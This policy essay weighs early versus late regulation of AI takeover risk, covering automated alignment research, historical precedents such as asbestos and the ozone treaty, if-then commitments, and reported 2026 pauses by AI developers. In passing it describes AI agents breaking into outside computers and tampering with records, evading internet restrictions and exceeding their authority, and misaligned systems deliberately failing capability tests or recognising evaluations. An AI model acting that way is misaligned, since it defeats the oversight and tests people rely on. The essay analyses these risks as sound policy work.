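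The study gives funders a good reason to postpone some work. If agents can search through hundreds of training methods cheaply, paying people to do the same search is wasteful. But agents can't start that search until someone has noticed a fault and built a good test for it. Cheap AI labour therefore makes early work on tests more valuable, because each new test gives the agents another problem to work on.

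### Checking the work of AI researchers

A misaligned agent might sabotage the research it was doing. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that the plan to automate alignment research could fail even without sabotage. They mainly worry that honest mistakes would add up to a convincing but false assurance that a dangerous system was safe.

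Some research is easy to check, such as a mathematical proof or a program that either runs or crashes. It is much harder to judge whether a powerful system that behaves well in tests will also behave well in use. Training makes this harder still, because agents that learn from human approval get better at producing work that looks right to humans, and the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make errors that few people would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that gives a test for scheming a file name so obvious that the model being tested can tell what it is.

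Errors are especially dangerous when many studies share them. Suppose five studies all find a system safe, and each had a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five missed it is one in 100,000. If there is a 2% chance that all five missed it because they rely on the same false assumption, the chance is at least 2%, or 2,000 times higher. Copies of one AI model may well make the same assumption, so a thousand studies by them could provide much less reassurance than a thousand independent studies.

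Carlsmith is more hopeful about research that resembles ordinary science, because people have a good record of judging experiments. He would first use AI systems for a huge amount of experimental work, including work on better ways to check research that experiments can't settle. Bowkis and colleagues reply that science usually corrects its mistakes through repeated trial and error, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

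Carlsmith's plan is reasonable for systems that are too weak to do great harm, because researchers can survive their mistakes and learn from them. The plan gets riskier as the systems grow stronger, and current methods of checking them are not good enough to remove that worry. After studying the break-ins by its models, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not warned it of such severe misalignment. An agent that improves a model's audit score may therefore leave serious faults unfixed.

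Another difficulty is that AI agents may speed up capabilities research before they speed up safety research, because gains in capability are usually easier to measure. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the institute's alignment team, adds that some safety results may be dangerous to test in practice. Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of escaping control could also do expert alignment research, so developers would probably have such help for at least some time before the danger is greatest. That period could be short, and developers who had not prepared might waste much of it.

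Preparation would take human labour. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work for AI systems to learn from and few experts who can judge what those systems produce. Training more experts takes years, and they would be useful whether the AI researchers turned out to be excellent or unreliable. But nobody needs to buy the computing power to run thousands of AI researchers until they are good enough to use. A funder could reasonably save for that expense now, while paying people to build the tests and learn to check the results.

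## What early and late action cost with other technologies

People who want to wait and people who want to act early both cite history. Hanson points to places that refused a big change and suffered for it. His opponents point to hazards that governments tolerated for decades after the first warnings.

### Places that blocked big changes

In his 2026 essay *This Time Is Always Different*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson observes that most of the huge changes of recent centuries were unprecedented in some respect. People who opposed one of these changes had usually welcomed earlier ones, and they could describe how the new one might cause enormous losses. He thinks the regions that blocked such changes mostly fared badly, so he wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be worse than the usual big change. AI may bring faster change than earlier shifts did, and AI systems might lie, but he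 does not think such differences put AI in a separate category.

The essay doesn't name any regions or count cases. When a reader asked for an example, someone who appears to be Hanson replied that nuclear energy was the classic one.

Another reader argued that selection bias is a problem here. Opponents who are right about a danger often win, so the worst proposals never happen, and the changes that do happen look safer than the full set of proposals. In 1960 and 1961, for example, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children, mostly in countries that had allowed it. A single drug is a much smaller change than Hanson has in mind, but his average depends on whether it includes such cases.

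A third reader of Overcoming Bias objected that all this evidence is regional. We can see what a region lost because the rest of the world went ahead, which wouldn't happen in a worldwide pause. Some of those losses came from falling behind neighbours in trade and war, which wouldn't happen either if everyone stopped together. But a region that refuses a technology can later copy it from neighbours who have tested it, an option the world as a whole would lack. The regional record is therefore weak evidence for or against a worldwide slowdown. It is more relevant to a ban in one country, which would be less worthwhile for AI than for reactors because a takeover that began abroad could still reach that country.

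Hanson's prediction that a committee would never end a pause has at least one partial counterexample. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined the DNA of different species. They met at Asilomar in California the next year and agreed to resume under safety rules, which the US government relaxed within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen. That halt was short and voluntary, and most of the people involved wanted to restart their experiments, so it is only weak evidence about a committee with power over a whole industry.

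### Nuclear power

In 2023 Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that rules inspired by nightmare scenarios had kept nuclear power from reaching most of its potential for seventy years. If he is right, the rules led to many deaths, because air pollution from coal kills far more people than reactors do. The NASA scientist Pushker Kharecha and a colleague estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths since 1971.

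American reactors became slower and more expensive to build. According to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months, but the same types routinely took 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that building costs more than doubled with each doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity. Indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, made up 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987.

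The Institute for Progress, a think tank, cites this figure and blames growing regulation for the extra labour. A 1988 government account, which Eash-Gates and colleagues quote, lists new safety rules as the first cause, but also includes inflexible quality checks, low morale, and work that crews had to redo because designs kept changing.

Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated why the cost of one part of a nuclear plant, the airtight containment building around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. About 30% of the rise came from safety supervision that interrupted work on the site. Another 30% came from changes in design and methods, and most of the rest came from other declines in productivity, such as crews waiting for tools and materials. Regulation's full share could be higher than 30%, because safety also motivated some of the design changes. That share may not hold for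 the whole plant, since the containment building accounts for only 3% to 4% of the plant's cost.

Other evidence is mixed. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build where pro-environmental attitudes and policies are stronger, which suggests that local opposition raises costs. French costs rose less steeply than American ones, but France also had a single state-owned utility that built many plants to a few designs. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is skeptical of regulation, attributes recent Western delays to design choices and mismanagement as well as regulation.

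American utilities were also cutting back their plans for nuclear plants before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), report that by late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants and cancelled nine. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had forecast.

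Regulation was therefore an important cause of the industry's decline in the United States, but the research does not show that it prevented most of the growth. Some of the waste occurred because requirements changed during construction. That is a good argument against adding rules in response to each new fear, and also an argument for settling the main requirements before an industry has invested heavily.

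### Asbestos

The European Environment Agency, an EU advisory body, collected examples of the opposite mistake in a 2001 volume and a sequel, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of the first volume, explains that the editors asked in each case when the first credible warning came and what the authorities then did.

Asbestos is among the worst cases of late action. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later a patient told a London doctor that he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom, but nobody checked his story. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, traces what followed.

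| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1906 | A French inspector reports some 50 deaths among textile workers |
| 1918 | American and Canadian insurers are refusing to cover asbestos workers |
| 1930 | A British study finds lung disease in 66% of workers with 20 years' service |
| 1931 | Britain introduces dust rules but brings only two prosecutions by 1968 |
| 1955 | Richard Doll finds ten times the normal rate of lung cancer in long-serving workers |
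| 1960 | Researchers link asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that is nearly always fatal |
| 1999 | Britain's ban on all asbestos takes effect |

Around 2000, experts expected asbestos to kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the European Union over the following decades. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. According to a Dutch estimate from a study for Greenpeace, a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims.

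The diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear. Each time doctors proved that past conditions had been deadly, factories had already reduced the dust, and managers could say the new conditions were safe, which nobody could refute for another generation. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". The same problem arises much faster with AI, because developers can answer each study of a model's faults by saying the next model is better, and researchers need months to check.

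Companies also resisted bad news. Directors of the manufacturer Turner Brothers tried to suppress Doll's findings about their workers. Such behaviour is common, and Le Menestrel and Rode's *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings* treats economic motives as a main explanation of why companies ignore hazards. AI developers have similar economic motives.

In 1898, Deane's report would have justified a survey of asbestos workers' health and deaths, which Gee and Greenberg say was possible at the time. It would not have justified a ban, because asbestos was protecting people from fires and nobody knew that it caused cancer. Asbestos is therefore a much stronger precedent for early research and monitoring than for early prohibition.

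### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The 2001 volume cannot show how often early action is wasted, because governments acted too late in all of its cases. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner therefore searched for such examples, using work that Hansen had published in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They found 88 alleged cases in the literature. They counted a case as a false alarm only if authorities had imposed regulation and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected harm did not exist.

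| Verdict | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence remained unsettled | 32 |
| Authorities never regulated | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were an American swine flu vaccination programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra planting of corn against a blight that did less damage than expected. These make up about 5% of the 88 cases, but the other 95% of precautions were not necessarily justified. Among the 32 cases in which Hansen and Tickner judged the original risk either real or false, one in eight was a false alarm. If every unsettled risk proved harmless, false alarms would rise from four to 36.

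The choice of cases could bias the result either way. Most came from a few critics of regulation, who had reason to pick convincing examples, yet few held up. But the critics were careless, and their lists included damage to the ozone layer, which is a real problem. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study called some risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. False alarms are also harder to discover than missed dangers, which leave victims, because a safe product that governments ban never builds up a record of safe use.

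The definition also excludes the error that worries Hanson most, an excessive response to a real but small risk. Hansen and Tickner don't count nuclear power as a false alarm, partly because it is expensive. If regulation caused some of that expense, they are defending regulation by pointing to a cost it created.

Acting early can be reasonable even if the threat turns out to be a false alarm. In 1976 a new strain of flu, similar to the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, infected twelve soldiers at an American base, killing one. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. The 1957 pandemic had cost the country $7 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss that large, it was worth $135 million as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 2%.

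The flu pandemic that officials feared in 1976 never came. They stopped vaccinating after 40 million people had received the vaccine, because it appeared to cause a rare nerve disease. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Some officials thought this would be too slow, and in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before large outbreaks began. Waiting with a stockpile would have avoided most of the harm in 1976, but it could have failed badly in a year like 1957.

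### The ozone treaty

Governments acted faster on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere, break apart in strong sunlight and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

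Slides from a health network, CHE (2013), cite a United Nations estimate that action under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. The figures depend on a projection of what would have happened without the treaty, but the benefit was clearly large compared with the cost of replacing some industrial gases.

The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because the harm was measurable. Instruments on the ground and on satellites could track ozone, and doctors knew that ultraviolet light causes skin cancer. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few firms to supervise. Substitutes were available for some uses and feasible for others. The largest producer, DuPont, had cut back its search for them around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. The prospect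 of regulation therefore helped bring about the substitutes that made it affordable. Governments also began with a partial cut and moved to a full phase-out as the evidence improved.

Hanson could cite this case in support of his view, since most governments waited until the damage was visible. The spray-can ban is a better example of acting on a theory, and it was cheap because manufacturers already had pumps and other propellants.

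Only some of these advantages exist for AI. There are few frontier developers, and they depend on a few makers of advanced chips. But nobody has an instrument that measures how close a system is to escaping control, and an AI system, unlike ozone, may behave differently when somebody measures it. Substitution is also harder. A hospital can read scans with a narrow program instead of a general agent, but many companies want general agents because such agents can do almost any task.

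### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why societies so often get the timing wrong. People can easily change a new technology, but they can't yet foresee which of its effects will need changing. By the time the effects are clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. For example, by the time doctors had established that asbestos causes cancer, builders had put it into a vast number of homes, schools and hospitals.

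Hanson emphasises the first half of the dilemma, and people who want early action emphasise the second. Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can easily correct and deliberately looking for signs that those decisions were wrong. He did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. For AI, his approach would mean studying systems closely and keeping alternatives to them in working order, while leaving many detailed rules until later.

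AI systems are easier to withdraw than asbestos in some respects. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off in a day. It can no longer withdraw the model once it has published the weights, and withdrawal becomes very disruptive once customers have dismissed the people who used to do the work. A society that wants to defer rules on AI therefore has reason to monitor its growing dependence on these systems, and to limit that dependence where going back would be hardest.

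### Mistakes that societies survived

Collingridge assumed that controlling a technology late is expensive but possible, which was true in every case above. When Britain banned asbestos a century after Deane's report, it still had a parliament to pass the ban and courts and inspectors to enforce it. Many people died needlessly, but the survivors learned from the mistake and could act on what they had learned. A successful AI takeover would leave people unable to correct their mistake.

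For the same reason, Hanson's record of big changes is less reassuring than it looks. Gee and Greenberg describe asbestos workers who pointed to healthy retired colleagues at the annual pensioners' party as proof that the factory was safe, but the workers who could have proved otherwise were dead. Similarly, only societies that survived their technologies can look back on them. If ten past changes had each carried a 5% chance of destroying civilisation, there would still have been about a 60% chance of surviving all ten, and the survivors would see only changes that civilisation had survived.

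Hanson could reply that changes which nearly destroyed civilisation should also have caused many smaller disasters, and that few past changes did. That is a fair reply for railways or electricity, but much less so for nuclear weapons, which people have nearly used by mistake more than once. The argument about survivors also applies to any new technology, so it gives no special reason to fear AI. The concrete reasons Hanson asks for have to come from AI systems themselves. One candidate is that AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers and tampered with records, whereas asbestos and CFCs could not interfere with investigations into their harms.

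The history is a good guide to AI failures that leave society intact, such as break-ins and faulty medical advice. If rules for these came late, people would lose money and some would die, but the rules could still work. For takeover, the closest precedents are actions that governments took before anyone had proved the harm, such as the spray-can ban and the swine flu programme. Both cost little compared with the losses they were meant to prevent, and officials ended the vaccinations within three months of starting them. A long worldwide halt to AI development would be far more expensive and harder to end, so these precedents support it much less than they support research, monitoring and narrow rules.

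## Laws and commitments made in advance

Legislators who find a long halt too burdensome today can still decide now what would make them impose one. A conditional commitment is a promise or rule made in advance that takes effect only if a stated event occurs, such as an AI system reaching a dangerous level of ability. It imposes little burden while the danger is remote, and legislators don't have to start drafting it during an emergency.

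### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on if-then commitments in 2023, explains them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Each commitment specifies a "tripwire" capability, a test for it, and the safeguards a developer must have once a system has that capability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the system's release and, if necessary, its development.

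In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire is the ability to coach someone without expertise through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. Developers can't test this ability directly, so they set easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these would probably be a poor weapons adviser. Once a model can give this coaching, the developer may release it only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal its weights. A developer that can't meet these conditions shouldn't even keep the model.

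People who disagree about whether or when AI will reach a dangerous capability can still accept a promise to adopt strong safeguards if it does. Someone who thinks the capability is close expects those safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay only for some testing.

The same design is harder to apply to takeover. A tripwire might be a system's ability to copy itself to outside computers and keep running there, or to sabotage the training of its successor without anyone noticing. But a misaligned system would have a reason to fail a test for these abilities on purpose, and it might recognise that it was being tested.

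Even when a test is done honestly, its result goes out of date. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months and the developer tests for it every six. The ability can grow 2.8-fold between tests, so the warning threshold has to be set at about 35% of the dangerous level. If the safeguards then take another six months to build, the threshold has to be about 12%. The Carnegie Endowment's primer recommends a buffer of this kind, but the larger the buffer, the more often harmless systems will cross the threshold.

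Preparing a rule in advance can greatly increase q, the chance of timely warning. Suppose 90% of real dangers produce convincing evidence, and the time left to act afterwards is equally likely to be anything from zero to four years. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law will be in time for half of these warnings, so q is 0.45. If the law already exists and takes three months to apply, q is 0.84. The break-even value in the two-period model's main example was about 0.82, so with these invented but not absurd numbers, waiting for evidence is reasonable if the law already exists and reckless if it doesn't.

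### Building capacity first

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI before they know what rules they will need. *Radical Optionality* starts from the possibility that AI could transform society within ten years as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a technology would have military uses, so governments would eventually oversee it in some way. Winter and Bullock point out that even people who think governments overregulated nuclear reactors don't want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons. Since it takes years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, a government that started only when the danger was obvious would probably regulate late and badly.

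They recommend reporting duties, independent audits, whistleblower protection and more government testing, and would avoid heavy restrictions for now. These measures are cheap for companies. For example, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor abandoned would have required about five developers to email the government every few months.

Winter and Bullock also say governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation, because a measure with a 5% chance of helping would still be worth its cost. This goes too far, because a 5% chance of a tiny improvement may be worth very little, and officials who work on one measure have less time for others. Their case for a well-staffed testing body doesn't depend on this claim.

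The break-ins of summer 2026 made their proposals more urgent. At an event in August, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient". He called for mandatory incident reports and a power to investigate to be in place before the next major incident.

### Rules that age badly

Dean Ball, a co-author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, but he opposes most early regulation. In an interview with Wiblin in September 2025, he argued that people don't yet understand the technology or its economics well enough to govern it, and that a premature rule could lock society into a bad arrangement. For example, he said, lawmakers might prepare for rogue AI when the real problem is a company with too much power. He also expects interest groups to capture any central AI regulator and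 use it to protect jobs.

His best example of a rule that becomes outdated is the compute threshold, which applies a law only to models trained with more than a stated amount of computing power. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold soon fails to cover models as capable as those it was written for. Thresholds based on cost have the same flaw. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and *Radical Optionality* reports that the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but the bill would probably not have covered the model even with them included.

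Ball would regulate companies according to how much they spend on research and development, a figure they already track for tax purposes and have more reason to overstate than to hide. But a small firm that stole a model's weights, or found a much cheaper way to train one, could stay below any spending threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition of a frontier model, which is quicker than passing a new law. Ball's worry about capture applies to that agency, since its officials might bend the definition, but a definition that isn't updated would become outdated.

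Ball does accept some early action, including transparency rules and whistleblower protection, because these would help in almost any future. He opposed SB 1047 but supported its milder successor, SB 53, after new "reasoning" models impressed him. He changed his mind in about a year, which is encouraging for people who want to wait for evidence, although SB 53 mostly requires disclosure.

People who fear AI takeover have their own reasons to worry about premature rules, because a weak law can be as hard to replace as a strict one. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in October 2026. It would have overridden much state law, and for that reason Zvi judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

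Tripwires can also become outdated. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers what people might have committed to in 2020, such as pausing if AI showed what looked like deception or misalignment. Models have since done this, and development has continued. The essay concludes that companies should pause now. Another possibility is that such a vague trigger would have covered behaviour that turned out to be fairly harmless in weak systems. Both views may be partly right, and a commitment can't settle the question unless it specifies how severe the behaviour must be.

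### How long laws take

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Recent AI laws have varied a good deal in speed.

| Law | First proposed | Legislators passed it | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 |
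| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | June 2025 | January 2027 |

The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added some during the negotiations, so the slow process at least let them respond to a change in the technology.

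The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices, were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. A law postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before the first would have applied. The Commission had proposed the postponement only eight months earlier. The delay has little bearing on takeover, but it shows that a date in a statute is a weak guarantee that duties will begin on time. Companies that expect a postponement also have less reason to prepare.

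The American laws passed faster partly because they require less. They mainly make frontier developers publish safety policies similar to those the companies were already writing voluntarily. A law that let officials stop a training run would meet far more resistance and would be unlikely to pass within a year.

A legislature can also pass a law that takes effect when a condition is met, rather than on a set date. LawAI describes an "automatability trigger", under which a law takes effect once AI has made it cheap to obey. Its sample clause would activate a ban on exporting certain dangerous models one month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds that a suitable screening tool exists. The tool must wrongly flag no more than 1% of permitted models, miss no more than 1% of forbidden ones, and cost no more than $10,000 per model. Supporters of regulation would agree to wait in return for an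 enacted law, which opponents would find harder to go back on than a promise to legislate later.

The trigger suits rules that are mainly paperwork. It is less suitable for takeover risk, because a dangerous system might arrive before there is a cheap and accurate way to recognise one. LawAI also admits that its clause does not force the Secretary to make the finding. A hostile administration could therefore keep the law from taking effect for years. Legislators could instead have the law take effect on a fixed date unless the Secretary publishes evidence that the condition has not been met, so that officials would have to justify any delay.

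### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies' own policies are the best test so far of whether conditional commitments survive competition. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy of September 2023, which said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

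The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the argument more fully. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic thus withdrew its promise because it expected to face a situation that, the policy concedes, "has not yet arisen".

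The company still commits to delay in two cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither case is likely to occur often. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead is unusual. In the second case, if four competitors each had an independent 70% chance of meeting the standard, all four would meet it only 24% of the time.

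Karnofsky had foreseen the problem and suggested that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause in case a less careful rival came close to building more capable models. He also thought that regulation would eventually have to replace voluntary promises. Anthropic made the duty to pause the exception, whereas a promise with a narrow escape clause would have kept it as the normal rule.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard and added public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished one goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its protections against biological weapons. Many outsiders were unimpressed, and Zvi's *Anthropic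 Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that some now consider safety commitments by AI companies worthless.

Anthropic had also changed its thresholds. Its first policy required stronger safeguards once a model could replicate and adapt autonomously. In October 2024 the company reduced this to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, because it had decided that the original threshold did not justify those safeguards. That may have been a sensible correction, but an outsider can't easily distinguish it from a company relaxing a rule as its models approach the limit.

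The threshold for automated AI research has been especially hard to define. Under the July version, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or looks set to, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR's autumn estimate of the speedup at Anthropic, the best available measurement, is almost exactly at that threshold. Its margin of error extends to both sides, so the decision is left to whoever interprets the estimate. In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

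### Pauses that nobody had promised

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, usually after something went wrong. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI suspended one kind of training for two weeks, Axios reported in August, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September, after another agent evaded restrictions on internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests.

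These decisions are evidence against the view that competition makes any pause impossible, since OpenAI had rivals close behind and a great deal of money at stake. The GPT-6.1 decision also resembles an if-then commitment, because the model failed a test and the company withheld it before customers were harmed. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold it. A developer would have much less commercial reason to withhold a deceptive system that worked well and passed its tests.

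OpenAI's formal thresholds had a less obvious effect. In 2024 Karnofsky described an OpenAI policy under which the company would halt further development if a model was still rated "critical" after safeguards. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the critical level for cyberattacks. Two days later it began releasing the model, with the most powerful cyber abilities restricted to a small group. This doesn't prove OpenAI broke a promise, since the older rule allowed for safeguards and the company had revised its policy in between. But much depends on who decides whether the safeguards are good enough, which in this case was OpenAI.

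Anthropic paused too, nine months after dropping its promise to do so. In an essay published on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also held back the general release of new advanced models. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

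Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. It points out that the company's October share filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that the company released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement to investors would be legally risky. A share filing is better evidence than an essay, but it shows only that a delay took place, and outsiders still can't tell whether six weeks was enough.

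The voluntary pauses lasted weeks or months and ended when the company chose. A danger that took two years to fix would be a much harder test, and that is when an if-then commitment is most valuable. Amodei himself concludes that the law has to set the pace.

### The dispute over pace

Amodei had opened this argument on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on the speed of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these. ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same and that Elon Musk, whose company also builds frontier models, agreed with Amodei.

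President Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported, and at the end of September he vowed never to "stifle" the technology. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and cited his own company's decision to delay a model over safety concerns. His example shows that a company can act alone when it sees a problem in its own product, but acting alone doesn't help with dangers that the company fails to see or that its rivals ignore.

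On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could still make later rules easier to apply if the companies give it real access.

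After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, Axios reported on 25 September. The Chinese government's statement the next day described the talks simply as a dialogue on AI. An incident channel could help both governments assess a warning, but it would not slow either country's developers.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called in November for laws on risk assessment, independent testing, embedded evaluators, AI systems that build their successors, and the general pace of development. Under his proposal, regulators could block a model's release or a company's internal use of it if the risk was unacceptable.

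The most specific proposal is a waiting period before a new frontier model may help build the next one. Anthropic now waits 14 days, with an exception for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, and compares the wait to the control rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The table shows how fast successive models could follow one another, relative to no waiting period, if all work on the next model stopped during the wait.

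| Time to build each model without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 90 days | 87% | 60% | 50% |
| 30 days | 68% | 33% | 25% |

The limit is mild while people do most of the work and becomes severe if AI shortens the cycle to a month. This is useful in a conditional rule, because the burden grows with the danger and nobody has to prove that a runaway acceleration has begun. The real effect would be smaller than in the table, since people and older models could continue the research during the wait. Developers could also split one large advance into several small ones and argue that none was a new frontier model.

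### Objections to slowing down

When one company delays, its rivals may continue. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four advanced models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing its delay. A national law would bind both companies but not Chinese ones, and Amodei thinks American models are generally no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American developers built two generations of models a year and each took 90 days longer, they could lose up to six months a year, and the lead might disappear in one or two years.

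That calculation assumes Chinese progress is independent of American progress. If Chinese companies learn partly from American models, slower American releases would slow them too. Time spent protecting model weights would also preserve some of the lead, because a thief who copies a model acquires years of work at once. The objection is still serious for long or repeated delays, and is the main reason to seek an agreement with China before adopting them.

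A slowdown could also concentrate power. In the same Freedom Bunker article, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would control it. He also fears that large developers would write the rules and shut out smaller competitors. A fixed 60-day wait gives officials little discretion, but Amodei's plan would let an agency extend it. If the agency could extend it indefinitely, it would be the committee that Hanson expects never to say yes. Legislators could reduce this risk by making each extension expire unless the agency published its evidence and a court could review it.

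Progress might then jump when the restriction ended, as Bostrom warned. If available computing power doubled every year during a two-year halt, the first training run afterwards could be four times as large as the last one before it, and researchers would have had no intermediate systems to study. A 90-day wait would allow an increase of only about 19%. The danger of a jump is a strong reason to prefer short waits between models over one long halt, unless the halt also limits the supply of chips.
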